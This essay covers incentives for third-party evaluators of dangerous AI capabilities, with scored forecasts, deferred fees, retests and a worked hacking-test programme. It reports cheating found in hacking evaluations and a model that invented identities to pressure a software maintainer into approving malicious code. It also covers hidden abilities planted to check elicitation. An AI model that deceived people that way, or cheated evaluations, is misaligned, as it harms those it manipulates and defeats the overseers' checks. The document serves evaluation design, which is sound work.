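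These restrictions take away much of what makes a bounty attractive. Maillart and colleagues point out that choosing participants is expensive and leaves fewer of them. Secrecy also removes the public recognition that motivates many people to enter, so the organiser has to replace it with money. Every entrant, including the losers, learns how to get more dangerous work out of a model. Rethink Priorities was unsure whether safety bounties would still do more good than harm as models became more capable.

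If only four or five teams pass vetting, a buyer could probably hire most or all of them directly. Paying each team a fixed fee guarantees that they all search, which a prize doesn't, and gives the buyer more control over what they do with the results. For biological capabilities, fixed fees are usually a better use of the money than a prize.

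## Holding evaluators to what is found later

A bounty winner, a second team or a criminal may later get a model to do far more than its first evaluator did. If the evaluator loses nothing when this happens, the possibility gives them no reason to search harder. Auditors and rating agencies have long argued that they need no extra penalty, because a public mistake would ruin their reputation and then their business. Research on both professions suggests that the threat to reputation is enough only under conditions that mostly don't hold for AI evaluators.

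### Having other clients to lose

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that large audit firms are more independent than small ones because they have more clients. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, summarise the reasoning. Auditors bid low to win a client, lose money in the first year, and earn it back later as they learn the client's business. If the client leaves early, the auditor loses those later profits, which gives the client power over the auditor. But an auditor caught favouring one client may lose the later profits from all the others, so those profits work like a bond that the auditor forfeits for cheating.

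Suppose every client is equally profitable and an honest report would certainly lose the evaluator one of them. A lenient report then costs the evaluator more than an honest one only if it would lose more than one other client on average. That average is the chance of discovery, times the share of other clients who would leave, times the number of other clients. If the chance is 20% and half the others would leave, honesty is more profitable only for an evaluator with more than ten other clients. An evaluator who works for five leading AI developers has four. If regular retesting raised the chance of discovery to 60%, four would be enough.

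Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown auditors learn in this way, and that the link between having many clients and discovering a problem was vague. Fear of losing clients discourages auditors from hiding a fault they know about, but it discourages careless searching only if people also blame auditors for faults they missed.

Francis (2000) sent the SEC a study, written with Kenneth Reynolds, that tested DeAngelo's idea in the local offices of the five biggest audit firms. The average client accounted for about 8% of the sales an office audited, but no client accounted for more than 0.2% of the sales a whole firm audited. Among 2,439 struggling companies, those that mattered most to their local office were more likely to get a warning that they might fail. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors were protecting themselves from lawsuits and disgrace, which a large client's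 collapse makes worse. However, Francis held a professorship named after one of the five firms. Another of the five, Arthur Andersen, lost its reputation little more than a year later.

Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell in the three days after the firm admitted shredding a significant number of documents. Prices fell further for clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron. Investors seemed to value every company less if Andersen had approved its accounts. If so, a client has a good reason to leave a disgraced auditor.

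But Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, found another explanation. Oil prices fell sharply at the same time, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from its rivals' clients. Together, these could account for the larger losses, including those in Houston. Two other events in the scandal also gave little support to the reputation explanation. Andersen collapsed only after prosecutors had indicted it, so its collapse is weak evidence of what reputation does without legal action.

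### A name for accuracy and a name for leniency

DeAngelo's argument assumes that the other clients want an honest auditor. That may be true of companies that need investors to believe their accounts, but a developer hoping for a low score on a hacking test may not want an honest evaluator. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) models a rating agency with two reputations, one among investors for credibility and another among issuers for leniency. When there are few issuers, each comes back often enough to remember a favourable rating, so the agency may inflate its ratings to build a reputation for leniency. AI evaluation has very few developers, so by this reasoning an evaluator would benefit greatly from such a reputation.

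Losing its reputation can even make a rating agency more lenient. In July 2011, S&P discovered inconsistencies in how it rated one type of bond backed by commercial mortgages. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was about to close, the deal failed, and issuers stopped hiring S&P for bonds of that type for more than a year. *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) found that S&P then eased its standards compared with other agencies and won back some of the business. An earlier version, *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market* (2016), puts S&P's ratings 0.1 to 0.3 notches above those of Moody's and Fitch on the same bonds. The gap was wider for large deals and frequent issuers, and S&P showed no such change on other types of commercial mortgage bond. A buyer shouldn't assume that an evaluator will become more careful after an embarrassing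 miss.

An evaluator can exploit an excellent reputation. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) presents a model in which reputation disciplines a rating agency only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings. The paper cites as evidence the rising share of subprime mortgage bonds with top ratings over eight years, though this could have had other causes too. This result is still a good reason to keep retesting evaluators with spotless records, especially those that do little except test AI developers' models.

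Reputation does least to hold evaluators to account when they assess something new. Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, points out that an agency can't have a valuable reputation for rating a product it has never rated. Even if a bad rating damages the agency's reputation for rating other products, the income from a large enough new market makes up for that. AI evaluators often face tasks nobody has tested before, so readers have no record by which to judge them.

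### Forecasting the ceiling

It is hard to fault an evaluator for a null result, so the buyer should also require a forecast that later evidence could contradict. Before the model's release, the evaluator names a score they are 90% confident nobody could beat on a fixed set of tasks within a set budget. Later, another team tries to beat the score the evaluator achieved, within the same budget, and the forecast is checked against the best score so far.

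The buyer then applies a rule that statisticians call quantile scoring. The evaluator loses 0.9 for each point the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for each point it is below. If the outcome is 70, the evaluator loses 9 for a forecast of 60 and 1 for a forecast of 80. The larger penalty for guessing too low suits a buyer who worries most about underestimating a model.

To see why honesty is the best policy, suppose the evaluator is thinking of raising the forecast by one point. If the outcome turns out to be above the forecast, the extra point saves 0.9. If it turns out to be below, the extra point costs 0.1. Let *F* be the probability that the outcome is below the forecast. The expected change in the cost is

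0.1*F* − 0.9(1 − *F*) = *F* − 0.9.

This is negative when *F* is below 90%, so the evaluator gains by raising the forecast. It is positive when *F* is above 90%, so the evaluator gains by lowering the forecast. The forecast that costs the evaluator least on average is therefore their true 90th percentile.

In an invented example, an evaluator has reached a score of 40. They think there is a 30% chance that nobody will do better, a 30% chance that the best score will be 50, a 20% chance of 60, a 15% chance of 70 and a 5% chance of 80. Their 90th percentile is 70, because they see only an 80% chance that the best score will be 60 or less.

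| Forecast | Expected cost, points |
|---|---|
| 40 | 12.15 |
| 50 | 6.15 |
| 60 | 3.15 |
| 70 | 2.15 |
| 80 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 4.65 |

An evaluator who forecasts 40, as if their own score were the most the model can do, expects to pay more than five times as much as an honest one. An evaluator who forecasts 100 to be safe expects to pay more than twice as much as an honest one.

The forecast also helps with a problem that Buck, of Redwood Research, raises in notes on third-party risk assessment. If a developer refuses access, the assessor can give it a bad mark, which encourages openness but may misstate the risk. The assessor can instead give a best guess, but then a developer with something to hide benefits from hiding it. An evaluator with poor access is less certain what the model can do, so the 90th percentile of their honest forecast will usually be higher. This gives the developer a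 reason to be open without requiring the evaluator to exaggerate.

Buck also distinguishes reports that state their evidence from those that rest on facts the reader can't see. A forecast can be useful even in the second kind, because a later test can check the number without anyone revealing how the evaluator arrived at it.

### Holding back part of the fee

A score alone may not motivate evaluators, so the buyer can hold back part of the fee and deduct from it if a forecast turns out to be bad. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) offers theoretical support, using a model in which nobody can observe how hard a rating agency works. The best contract in that model makes the agency's fee depend on both the rating and how the investment later performs.

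The dollar penalty per point has to be large enough to justify the cost of the search. Suppose that after 10 hours an evaluator thinks the best reachable score is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100. Their honest forecast is 92, and they will lose 3.6 points on average. After 75 hours they have narrowed the range to 20 points, say 50 to 70. Their forecast is now 68, and their average loss is 0.9 points. The extra 65 hours cost $13,000 at the earlier rate of $200 an hour and save 2.7 points, so the evaluator comes out ahead if the penalty is more than about $4,800 per point.

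At $5,000 a point, a buyer might hold back $75,000, a quarter of the $300,000 fee assumed for the pooled fund. That would cover an outcome nearly 17 points above the forecast. Beyond that, the evaluator has nothing more to lose, so it has less reason to allow for very large surprises.

These sums are too small to offset a developer's power to withdraw business. In the table, lowering an honest forecast from 70 to 60 costs the evaluator $5,000 on average, or one point. An evaluator who could keep $50,000 of future business that way would have a financial incentive to do it. Scored forecasts therefore work best when the developer doesn't choose the evaluator.

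Hunt's proposal for rating agencies is harsher. An agency would have to give up its profits on ratings of a new product if the product's performance showed that the ratings were poor, unless it had disclosed their low quality at the time. Under a similar rule, an evaluator could keep its fee by admitting in the report that, for instance, nobody had tried fine-tuning. A ceiling forecast makes that admission more precise, because a hurried evaluator has to give a numerical estimate of what it may have missed.

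*On Duopoly and Compensation Games in the Credit Rating Industry* (Rhee, 2014) instead proposes that the largest agencies pay a small share of revenue into a pot, which the regulator would periodically award to the most accurate one. AI evaluators make few forecasts, so this prize could favor dishonest ones. In the earlier example, an evaluator who forecasts 60 beats an honest rival's 70 whenever the outcome is 60 or less, which happens 80% of the time. The honest forecast still costs less on average, but that advantage shows up only over many forecasts. A fixed price per point avoids this problem.

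Deferred pay can also make people reluctant to correct themselves. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh found that the best contract over two periods makes rating agencies slow to acknowledge mistakes. The strongest incentive for an accurate first rating is a payment the agency receives only if its second rating agrees with the first and both prove correct. An evaluator who realises in March that January's forecast was too low may similarly prefer to keep quiet.

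A buyer can reduce this problem by basing half the deduction on the original forecast and half on whichever forecast was in force during the year. If the first forecast was 60, the evaluator raised it to 75 after three months, and the outcome was 70, the deduction falls from 9 points to about 6. The original forecast counts for half because people relied on it when they decided whether to release the model.

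A fee based on how well an evaluator's forecasts score doesn't favour good or bad news about the model, and neither does a bonus for finding planted abilities. Embedded evaluators who read the AI Evaluator Forum's letter strictly could have their forecasts scored and published without their pay depending on the scores.

### Making the later test fair

When a later team beats an evaluator's score, the evaluator can sometimes rightly say that better tools have come along since. The buyer can therefore ask for two forecasts, one of the best score possible with the tools available at the time and one of the best score possible with any tools a year later. A second team would test the first forecast within about three months, using only the older tools, and its result would determine the deferred fee, though that team may still benefit from hindsight about which ideas work. The developer can use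 the one-year forecast to decide how large a safety margin it needs, but that score will depend more on other people's inventions than on the evaluator's effort. The contract should set the budget for both forecasts in staff hours and tokens, because the same money may buy much more computing a year later.

Results also go out of date when the model changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A forecast should therefore name a version of the model and an expiry date. The developer should keep a copy of that version and provide it for the retest. Otherwise a routine update would let both the developer and the evaluator avoid an embarrassing result.

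Few models now get a second test, and an evaluator who doesn't expect one has no reason to worry about it. If a fund retests only one model in five, it has to charge five times as much per point to have the same effect as retesting every model. The held-back sum would then be $375,000, more than the whole fee. Retesting half the models would lower that sum to $150,000, which a well-funded evaluator might accept. For the hypothetical fund with 90 tests a year, 45 retests at $96,000 each would add about $4.3 million, not counting computing costs.

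Choosing the repeat tests at random also keeps the forecasts honest. If the fund retested only results that looked suspicious, the outcomes would be unusually high, and honest evaluators would lose money until they learned to inflate their forecasts.

The first evaluator would also like the second team to fail. They could leave the team a confusing scaffold, or recommend a friendly rival who expects the same favour next year. *An experimental investigation of rating-market regulation* (Keser, Özgümüs and colleagues, 2017) suggests that financial penalties alone may not prevent such favours. In its game, penalties for false ratings made honesty the more profitable choice. Players acting as issuers often paid for ratings anyway, and players acting as rating agencies often gave them falsely good ratings in return.

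The fund should pick the second team itself and never let two evaluators retest each other's results. It can also pay the second team for each point above the first evaluator's score, if the higher score is independently replicated, as for any finder's fee.

### Publishing track records

A public record could let buyers compare evaluators instead of relying on vague reputations. Companies seem to use such information when choosing auditors. Erinc, in a thesis chapter written with Angela Pettinicchio, found that companies tended to prefer those who did better in inspections by the American board that oversees auditors. AI developers may prefer evaluators with worse records unless regulators, customers or insurers insist on good ones, so the record is most useful to a fund that assigns the work.

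An honest evaluator should see the outcome exceed about one forecast in ten. In 20 forecasts, this should happen twice on average, and would happen five or more times by chance only about 4% of the time. Counting misses isn't enough, because someone could forecast 100 nine times and zero once, and still miss one time in ten. If every outcome was 60, the average penalty for those forecasts would be 9 points, compared with 1 point for forecasting 70 every time. The record should therefore also show the evaluator's average penalty, next to that of other evaluators on the same models, since some models are harder to predict.

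An evaluator who tests four models a year would need five years to make 20 forecasts. Rhee suggests a "shadow competition" to help smaller rating agencies establish themselves, and a similar scheme would work here. Newcomers could read the first evaluator's logs, under the same secrecy rules, and file their own forecasts without running the test. The fund would get extra opinions cheaply and learn which newcomers deserve a contract.

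The record should name the people who led each test, because they may move between organisations. But a past mistake is a poor reason to exclude an evaluator for life. BYU Marriott's *BYU Study* reports that accountants who lived through Andersen's collapse outperformed their peers 20 years later and had become more sceptical of clients, although those who stayed in the profession may have been better to begin with.

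Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of auditors' work. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could keep the forecasts, arrange the retests and publish the scores.

### Liability and insurance

Courts could also make evaluators pay for missing a dangerous capability. *Ratings Reform* (Coffee, 2011) lists rating agencies' near immunity from liability among the reasons they had too little incentive to be accurate before the 2008 financial crisis. By one estimate it cites, 36% of one class of complex securities built on American loans had defaulted by July 2008. The studies that found auditors willing to warn about important clients also discuss auditors' fear of lawsuits.

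The usual objection to heavy liability is that it would drive out small evaluators and make the rest write vaguer reports. Both effects are plausible. A 2% chance of a $50 million claim costs $1 million on average, over three times the assumed fee for a test. Only large firms could take that risk, and some of them have other business with developers. Lawyers would also advise evaluators to write that no capability can be ruled out. Requiring a number wouldn't help much, because evaluators could protect themselves by reporting 100.

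NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from a US government agency that advises on technology policy, records a different response from one commenter, who thought that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should come as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Such questions would suit checks on whether the evaluator made ten attempts at each task or used the promised token budget, but not findings about what a model can do, because no honest evaluator can say for certain that a model is unable to do something.

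Evaluators should therefore be liable for their conduct, such as inventing logs, hiding a finding or skipping work the contract required, but not for a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established best practice, designed to avoid a gap in liability. Liability for deliberate fraud should have no cap, but for careless work a cap of twice the fee would keep the risk affordable. At the same 2% chance of a claim, a $600,000 cap would cost the evaluator an average of $12,000 a test.

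Insurance would spread that cost, and an insurer could charge less to evaluators with good forecasting records. It might also demand to see the logs before renewing a policy, which would give someone outside the industry a financial reason to read them. But insurers may not offer this coverage. Brundage and colleagues note that some have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and urge governments to settle those requests quickly. Until then, a buyer who requires insurance should first check that a small evaluator can get it, and be ready to pay the premium.

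## A worked example: a $1 million test of hacking ability

The programme below is hypothetical. A developer has almost finished a new model and needs to learn before release whether it can break into a company's network without human help. The developer gives $1 million to a trustee with no ties to the developer, who chooses and pays the evaluators.

| Part | Sum | How the trustee spends it |
|---|---|---|
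| Main evaluator | $450,000 | $240,000 for 1,200 hours of elicitation, $100,000 to hire test networks for everyone, $70,000 for reading transcripts and writing the report, $40,000 in reserve for unexpected abilities |
| Second team | $200,000 | $120,000 for 600 hours of elicitation, $50,000 for transcripts and write-up, up to $30,000 for beating the main evaluator's score |
| Planted capabilities | $100,000 | $30,000 to hide ten abilities, $50,000 for bonuses of $5,000 per find, $12,000 to confirm the finds, $8,000 to inspect the logs |
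| Vetted bounty | $150,000 | $80,000 in prizes, $40,000 shared by eight teams that submit a working entry, $30,000 for vetting and scoring |
| Held back for a year | $100,000 | Goes to the main evaluator, minus a deduction if its forecast was bad |

The main evaluator and the second team each spend 600 hours on work that applies to the real model, although the main evaluator earns more than twice as much. The main evaluator receives six models under code names: the real one, a decoy with harmless quirks, and four copies with ten hidden abilities between them. It spends 480 hours on tools that work for all six and 120 hours on each model. The second team spends all 600 of its hours on the real model.

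### Whether the sums are realistic

The main evaluator's fee is in line with the few published prices. The British government paid £293,151, or about $380,000 at $1.30 to the pound, for just under three months of hacking evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice, according to its public register, Contracts Finder (2024). METR's study at Anthropic took about 1,100 hours, judging by the staffing that Bot Mutiny reports. Those hours would cost about $220,000 at the $200 an hour used earlier, although METR took no payment.

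A million dollars is probably not enough to build new test networks as well. Contracts Finder (2025) lists a £999,600 contract for simulated company networks for testing AI agents. Stotles' *Cyber Evaluations* records that Hack The Box received £590,500 for a set modelled on critical infrastructure. Constantin reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy.

The trustee therefore has to rent existing networks. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and hosting for many copies at once. The $100,000 for rental is a guess. The trustee should pay for some alterations in case earlier customers' results have ended up in training data.

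Computing costs more here than in AISI's shorter hacking tasks, where an attempt cost about $10. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. With a limit of $500 per attempt, a test of 100 attempts could cost $50,000. The two hired teams, eight bounty entries and a rerun of the winner would need eleven such tests, costing up to $550,000 before any practice runs. The developer supplies the tokens for these tests on top of the $1 million, though running its own model probably costs it less than the public price. It also pays the trustee separately.

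Evaluators may be harder to get than money. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR also has work inside OpenAI. The trustee should therefore book evaluators months ahead.

### The timetable

| Date | Step | Who decides | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–15 January 2027 | Effort target | Trustee, after consulting the developer | Statement of the attacker, budget and danger line |
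| 18–29 January | Selection | Trustee | Evaluators' answers on conflicts, and reasons for the choice |
| 1–5 February | Contract | Trustee, developer and both teams | Signed contracts and a sealed list of planted abilities |
| 8 February–19 March | Testing | Each team, within its contract | Logs, scores and the main evaluator's forecast |
| 22–26 March | Comparison | Trustee, advised by a log inspector | Table of both teams' results and the share of plants found |
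| 29 March–7 May | Bounty | Trustee | Rules, scored entries and entrants' logs |
| 10–21 May | Replication and report | Trustee confirms results, main evaluator drafts | Full report and a public version |
| May 2028 | Later scoring | Trustee | Scorecard and final payment |

**Effort target.** OpenAI says a model can reach its Critical threshold by carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The trustee translates this into success in 10% of 100 attempts, ten on each of ten hardened networks. At that rate and $500 an attempt, a criminal group would pay about $5,000 per break-in, which many could afford. A $200 limit would have been too low for GPT-6 Astra because it would have cut off more than half of the model's successful runs on Zero Energy.

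**Selection and contract.** The trustee picks the main evaluator for its track record in elicitation and the second team because its methods differ. Anyone who starts job talks with the developer leaves the test. METR was more lenient in its work with Anthropic. One of its staff received and declined a job offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The contracts include the minimum effort, stopping rule and publication rights described earlier. A neutral expert chooses the planted abilities and keeps the passwords. The developer's engineers need the finished model by late January to prepare the copies.

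**Testing.** The host rebuilds each network after every attempt to erase any progress the model made. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a paper from the think tank RAND, describes one AI model exploiting the progress that a different model had made on the same target. If each attempt lasts 43 hours, the host must run about 25 networks at once to finish 100 attempts in a week.

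On the last day, before seeing anyone else's results, the main evaluator names a score that it is 90% confident nobody could beat on similar networks. The forecast assumes current tools, 600 staff hours and $500 per attempt.

**Comparison.** The inspector checks every success and a sample of failures, because AISI has found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. The trustee then opens the sealed list and counts how many of the planted abilities the main evaluator found. If either team has already passed the 10% line, the trustee can cancel the bounty and spend the money on testing the developer's safeguards.

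**Bounty.** Eight vetted teams receive the version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and each submits one entry. The first to reach 20% wins $20,000, and the first to reach 30% wins another $60,000. The score needed for the first prize is above the danger line because an entry no better than the hired teams' methods could reach 10% by luck. If the teams are equally good and expect all the prizes to be won, each can expect to win $15,000 on average, enough to pay for 75 hours of work.

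**Report.** The developer reviews the main findings during the bounty, so only the bounty's results are new to it in May. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The trustee adds the share of plants found and the other teams' scores, which the main evaluator can't edit. The developer's board and a government institute get the full text.

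The report arrives about 15 weeks after testing begins. A company that releases a model every two months could run this test only for major new models, and would need a shorter one for updates.

**Later scoring.** The second team and the bounty test the forecast almost immediately, but the trustee waits a year in case somebody gets more from the saved model with the same tools and budget. Each penalty point under the earlier scoring rule costs the evaluator $5,000, so the $100,000 covers an outcome up to 22 points above the forecast.

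### If the main evaluator finds little of anything

Suppose neither hired team takes over any network. The main evaluator has spent all its hours and met the stopping rule, but it recovered only three of the ten planted abilities. If the model had a 30% chance of being dangerous beforehand, the main evaluator's null result lowers that chance to just 23%. Recovering three out of ten is compatible with a true recovery rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the chance that the model is dangerous could reasonably be as high as 29% or as low as 13%.

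The second team's failure is some evidence, but nobody has measured how good that team is. The trustee has $75,000 left from unclaimed bonuses and the unused reserve, enough for another 375 hours. In April, while the bounty goes ahead, the trustee gives the second team the same altered copies and the real model, all under new code names.

If the second team recovers eight plants and still can't break into a network with the real model, the two null results together lower the chance that the model can do it to about 6%. If the second team also recovers only three, the chance is still about 17%. These figures assume that the teams miss things independently and that real abilities are as easy to find as planted ones. If neither team can recover the other seven, those plants may have been too hard. That is a reason to change them next time, but it doesn't make the null result stronger.

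If the second team does badly too and no bounty entry succeeds, the report should state something like this:

Two teams each made 100 attempts, at up to $500 per attempt, to get the model to take over a test network, and none succeeded. Because each team recovered only three of the ten abilities that an expert had hidden in copies of the model, these null results are weak evidence, and the developer should not treat the model as unable to attack a company network.

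The developer should then act as if the model might be over the 10% threshold. It can delay the release while a stronger evaluator repeats the search, or release the model with the safeguards it would use if the model had passed the threshold. If the second team recovered eight plants, the developer could much more easily defend releasing the model with ordinary safeguards and testing it again when better tools appear.

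The main evaluator keeps its fixed fee because it did the work it promised, but it loses $35,000 in bonuses. The trustee records the three finds where future buyers can see them.

### If the bounty beats both teams

In the other case, the main evaluator succeeds in 4% of attempts and the second team in 7%. The main evaluator recovers eight plants and forecasts that nobody will beat 12%. Then a bounty team scores 38% with a scaffold in which several copies of the model share notes about the network. The scaffold scores 35% on a second hidden set of networks, and the transcripts show no cheating.

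Constantin (2026) reports a similar surprise in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. In 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. At first only Claude Mythos finished, but then a cheap piece of software around the models closed the gap. Booz Allen concluded that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk.

The report should lead with the highest confirmed score:

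The model took over test networks in 35 of 100 attempts using an outside team's scaffold, at a cost of no more than about $1,400 per success. Two hired teams had reached success rates of 4% and 7%. Nobody has shown that 35% is the most the model can do.

It shouldn't average the three scores, because an attacker would use the best method available. The public version should omit how the scaffold works.

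The developer should postpone the release and have the main evaluator spend a week combining the winning scaffold with both teams' methods. It should also run the scaffold on the models it has already released, since it may work on those too. Then it needs to test its safeguards against someone using the scaffold. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its hacking safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can rephrase a request and try again might still get through, so the developer also needs to watch accounts for repeated attempts. It should also protect the weights better.

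If the winner stayed within the forecast's budget, the main evaluator loses the whole $100,000, because the scoring rule's penalty for an outcome 23 points above the forecast is $103,500. Before recording the miss as carelessness, the trustee should check whether the winning idea was already standard practice in March.

### How people could defeat the programme

**Collusion.** The main evaluator could withhold a good scaffold and pass it to a friend who enters the bounty. The friend would win $80,000, but the evaluator would lose $100,000 if it had forecast 12%. Forecasting 35% would avoid the loss, but it would put the model over the danger line, and people would ask why the forecast was so far above the evaluator's own score of 4%. The two hired teams could also agree to stop early. The bounty gives outsiders a reason to expose them, unless those outsiders belong to the same small circle.

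**Leaked plants.** If someone at the developer gives the main evaluator the list of planted abilities, even a weak team can find all ten. If that team then finds no dangerous ability, readers would put the chance that the model has one at 12% or less, when it is 23%. To detect a leak, the neutral expert can add two abilities to the list that nobody has planted. An evaluator whose logs record a long search for both has probably seen the list.

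The developer could recommend a friendly second team that is likely to repeat a null result, or give the second team extra hints to embarrass a main evaluator it found too tough. The trustee should draw the second team by lot from a shortlist of teams with suitable methods, after the main evaluator has signed. It should also require the developer to answer technical questions in writing and send every answer to both teams.

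**Narrowing the scope** is the easiest method, because nobody has to cheat. The developer might persuade the trustee to leave out attacks that deceive a company's staff. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's account of an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. A test should therefore include simulated employees on an isolated network. Networks without defenders can cause the opposite error, making attacks look easier than they are. RAND recommends adding active defenders, so the trustee should include them on some networks and report those scores separately.

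### A version for $100,000

With a tenth of the money, the trustee could pay one evaluator $60,000 for 300 hours, including the report. Another $16,000 would rent a few ready-made networks, $8,000 would pay for a log inspection and $6,000 for two planted abilities. The remaining $10,000 would buy 50 hours from an outsider who reads the failed attempts and tries something new. The evaluator would still publish a forecast, but holding back $10,000 isn't worth the trouble when nobody has the budget to test the forecast properly.

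The biggest loss is the chance of a surprising result like the bounty's 35%. After writing the report and working on the altered copy, the evaluator might spend 200 hours on the real model. In the full programme, the two teams spend 1,200 hours and bounty entrants perhaps 600. The two plants can reveal a very poor search, but finding both wouldn't confirm a good one, because it shows only that the evaluator's true rate of finding plants is probably above 16%.

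The $100,000 test is just as good as the $1 million test at proving that a model is dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which would cost about $2,000 in tokens at the median price. The developer should therefore run the smaller test first. If the model crosses the danger line, the remaining $900,000 is better spent on safeguards. If it doesn't, the developer should pay for the wider search before relying on the null result.
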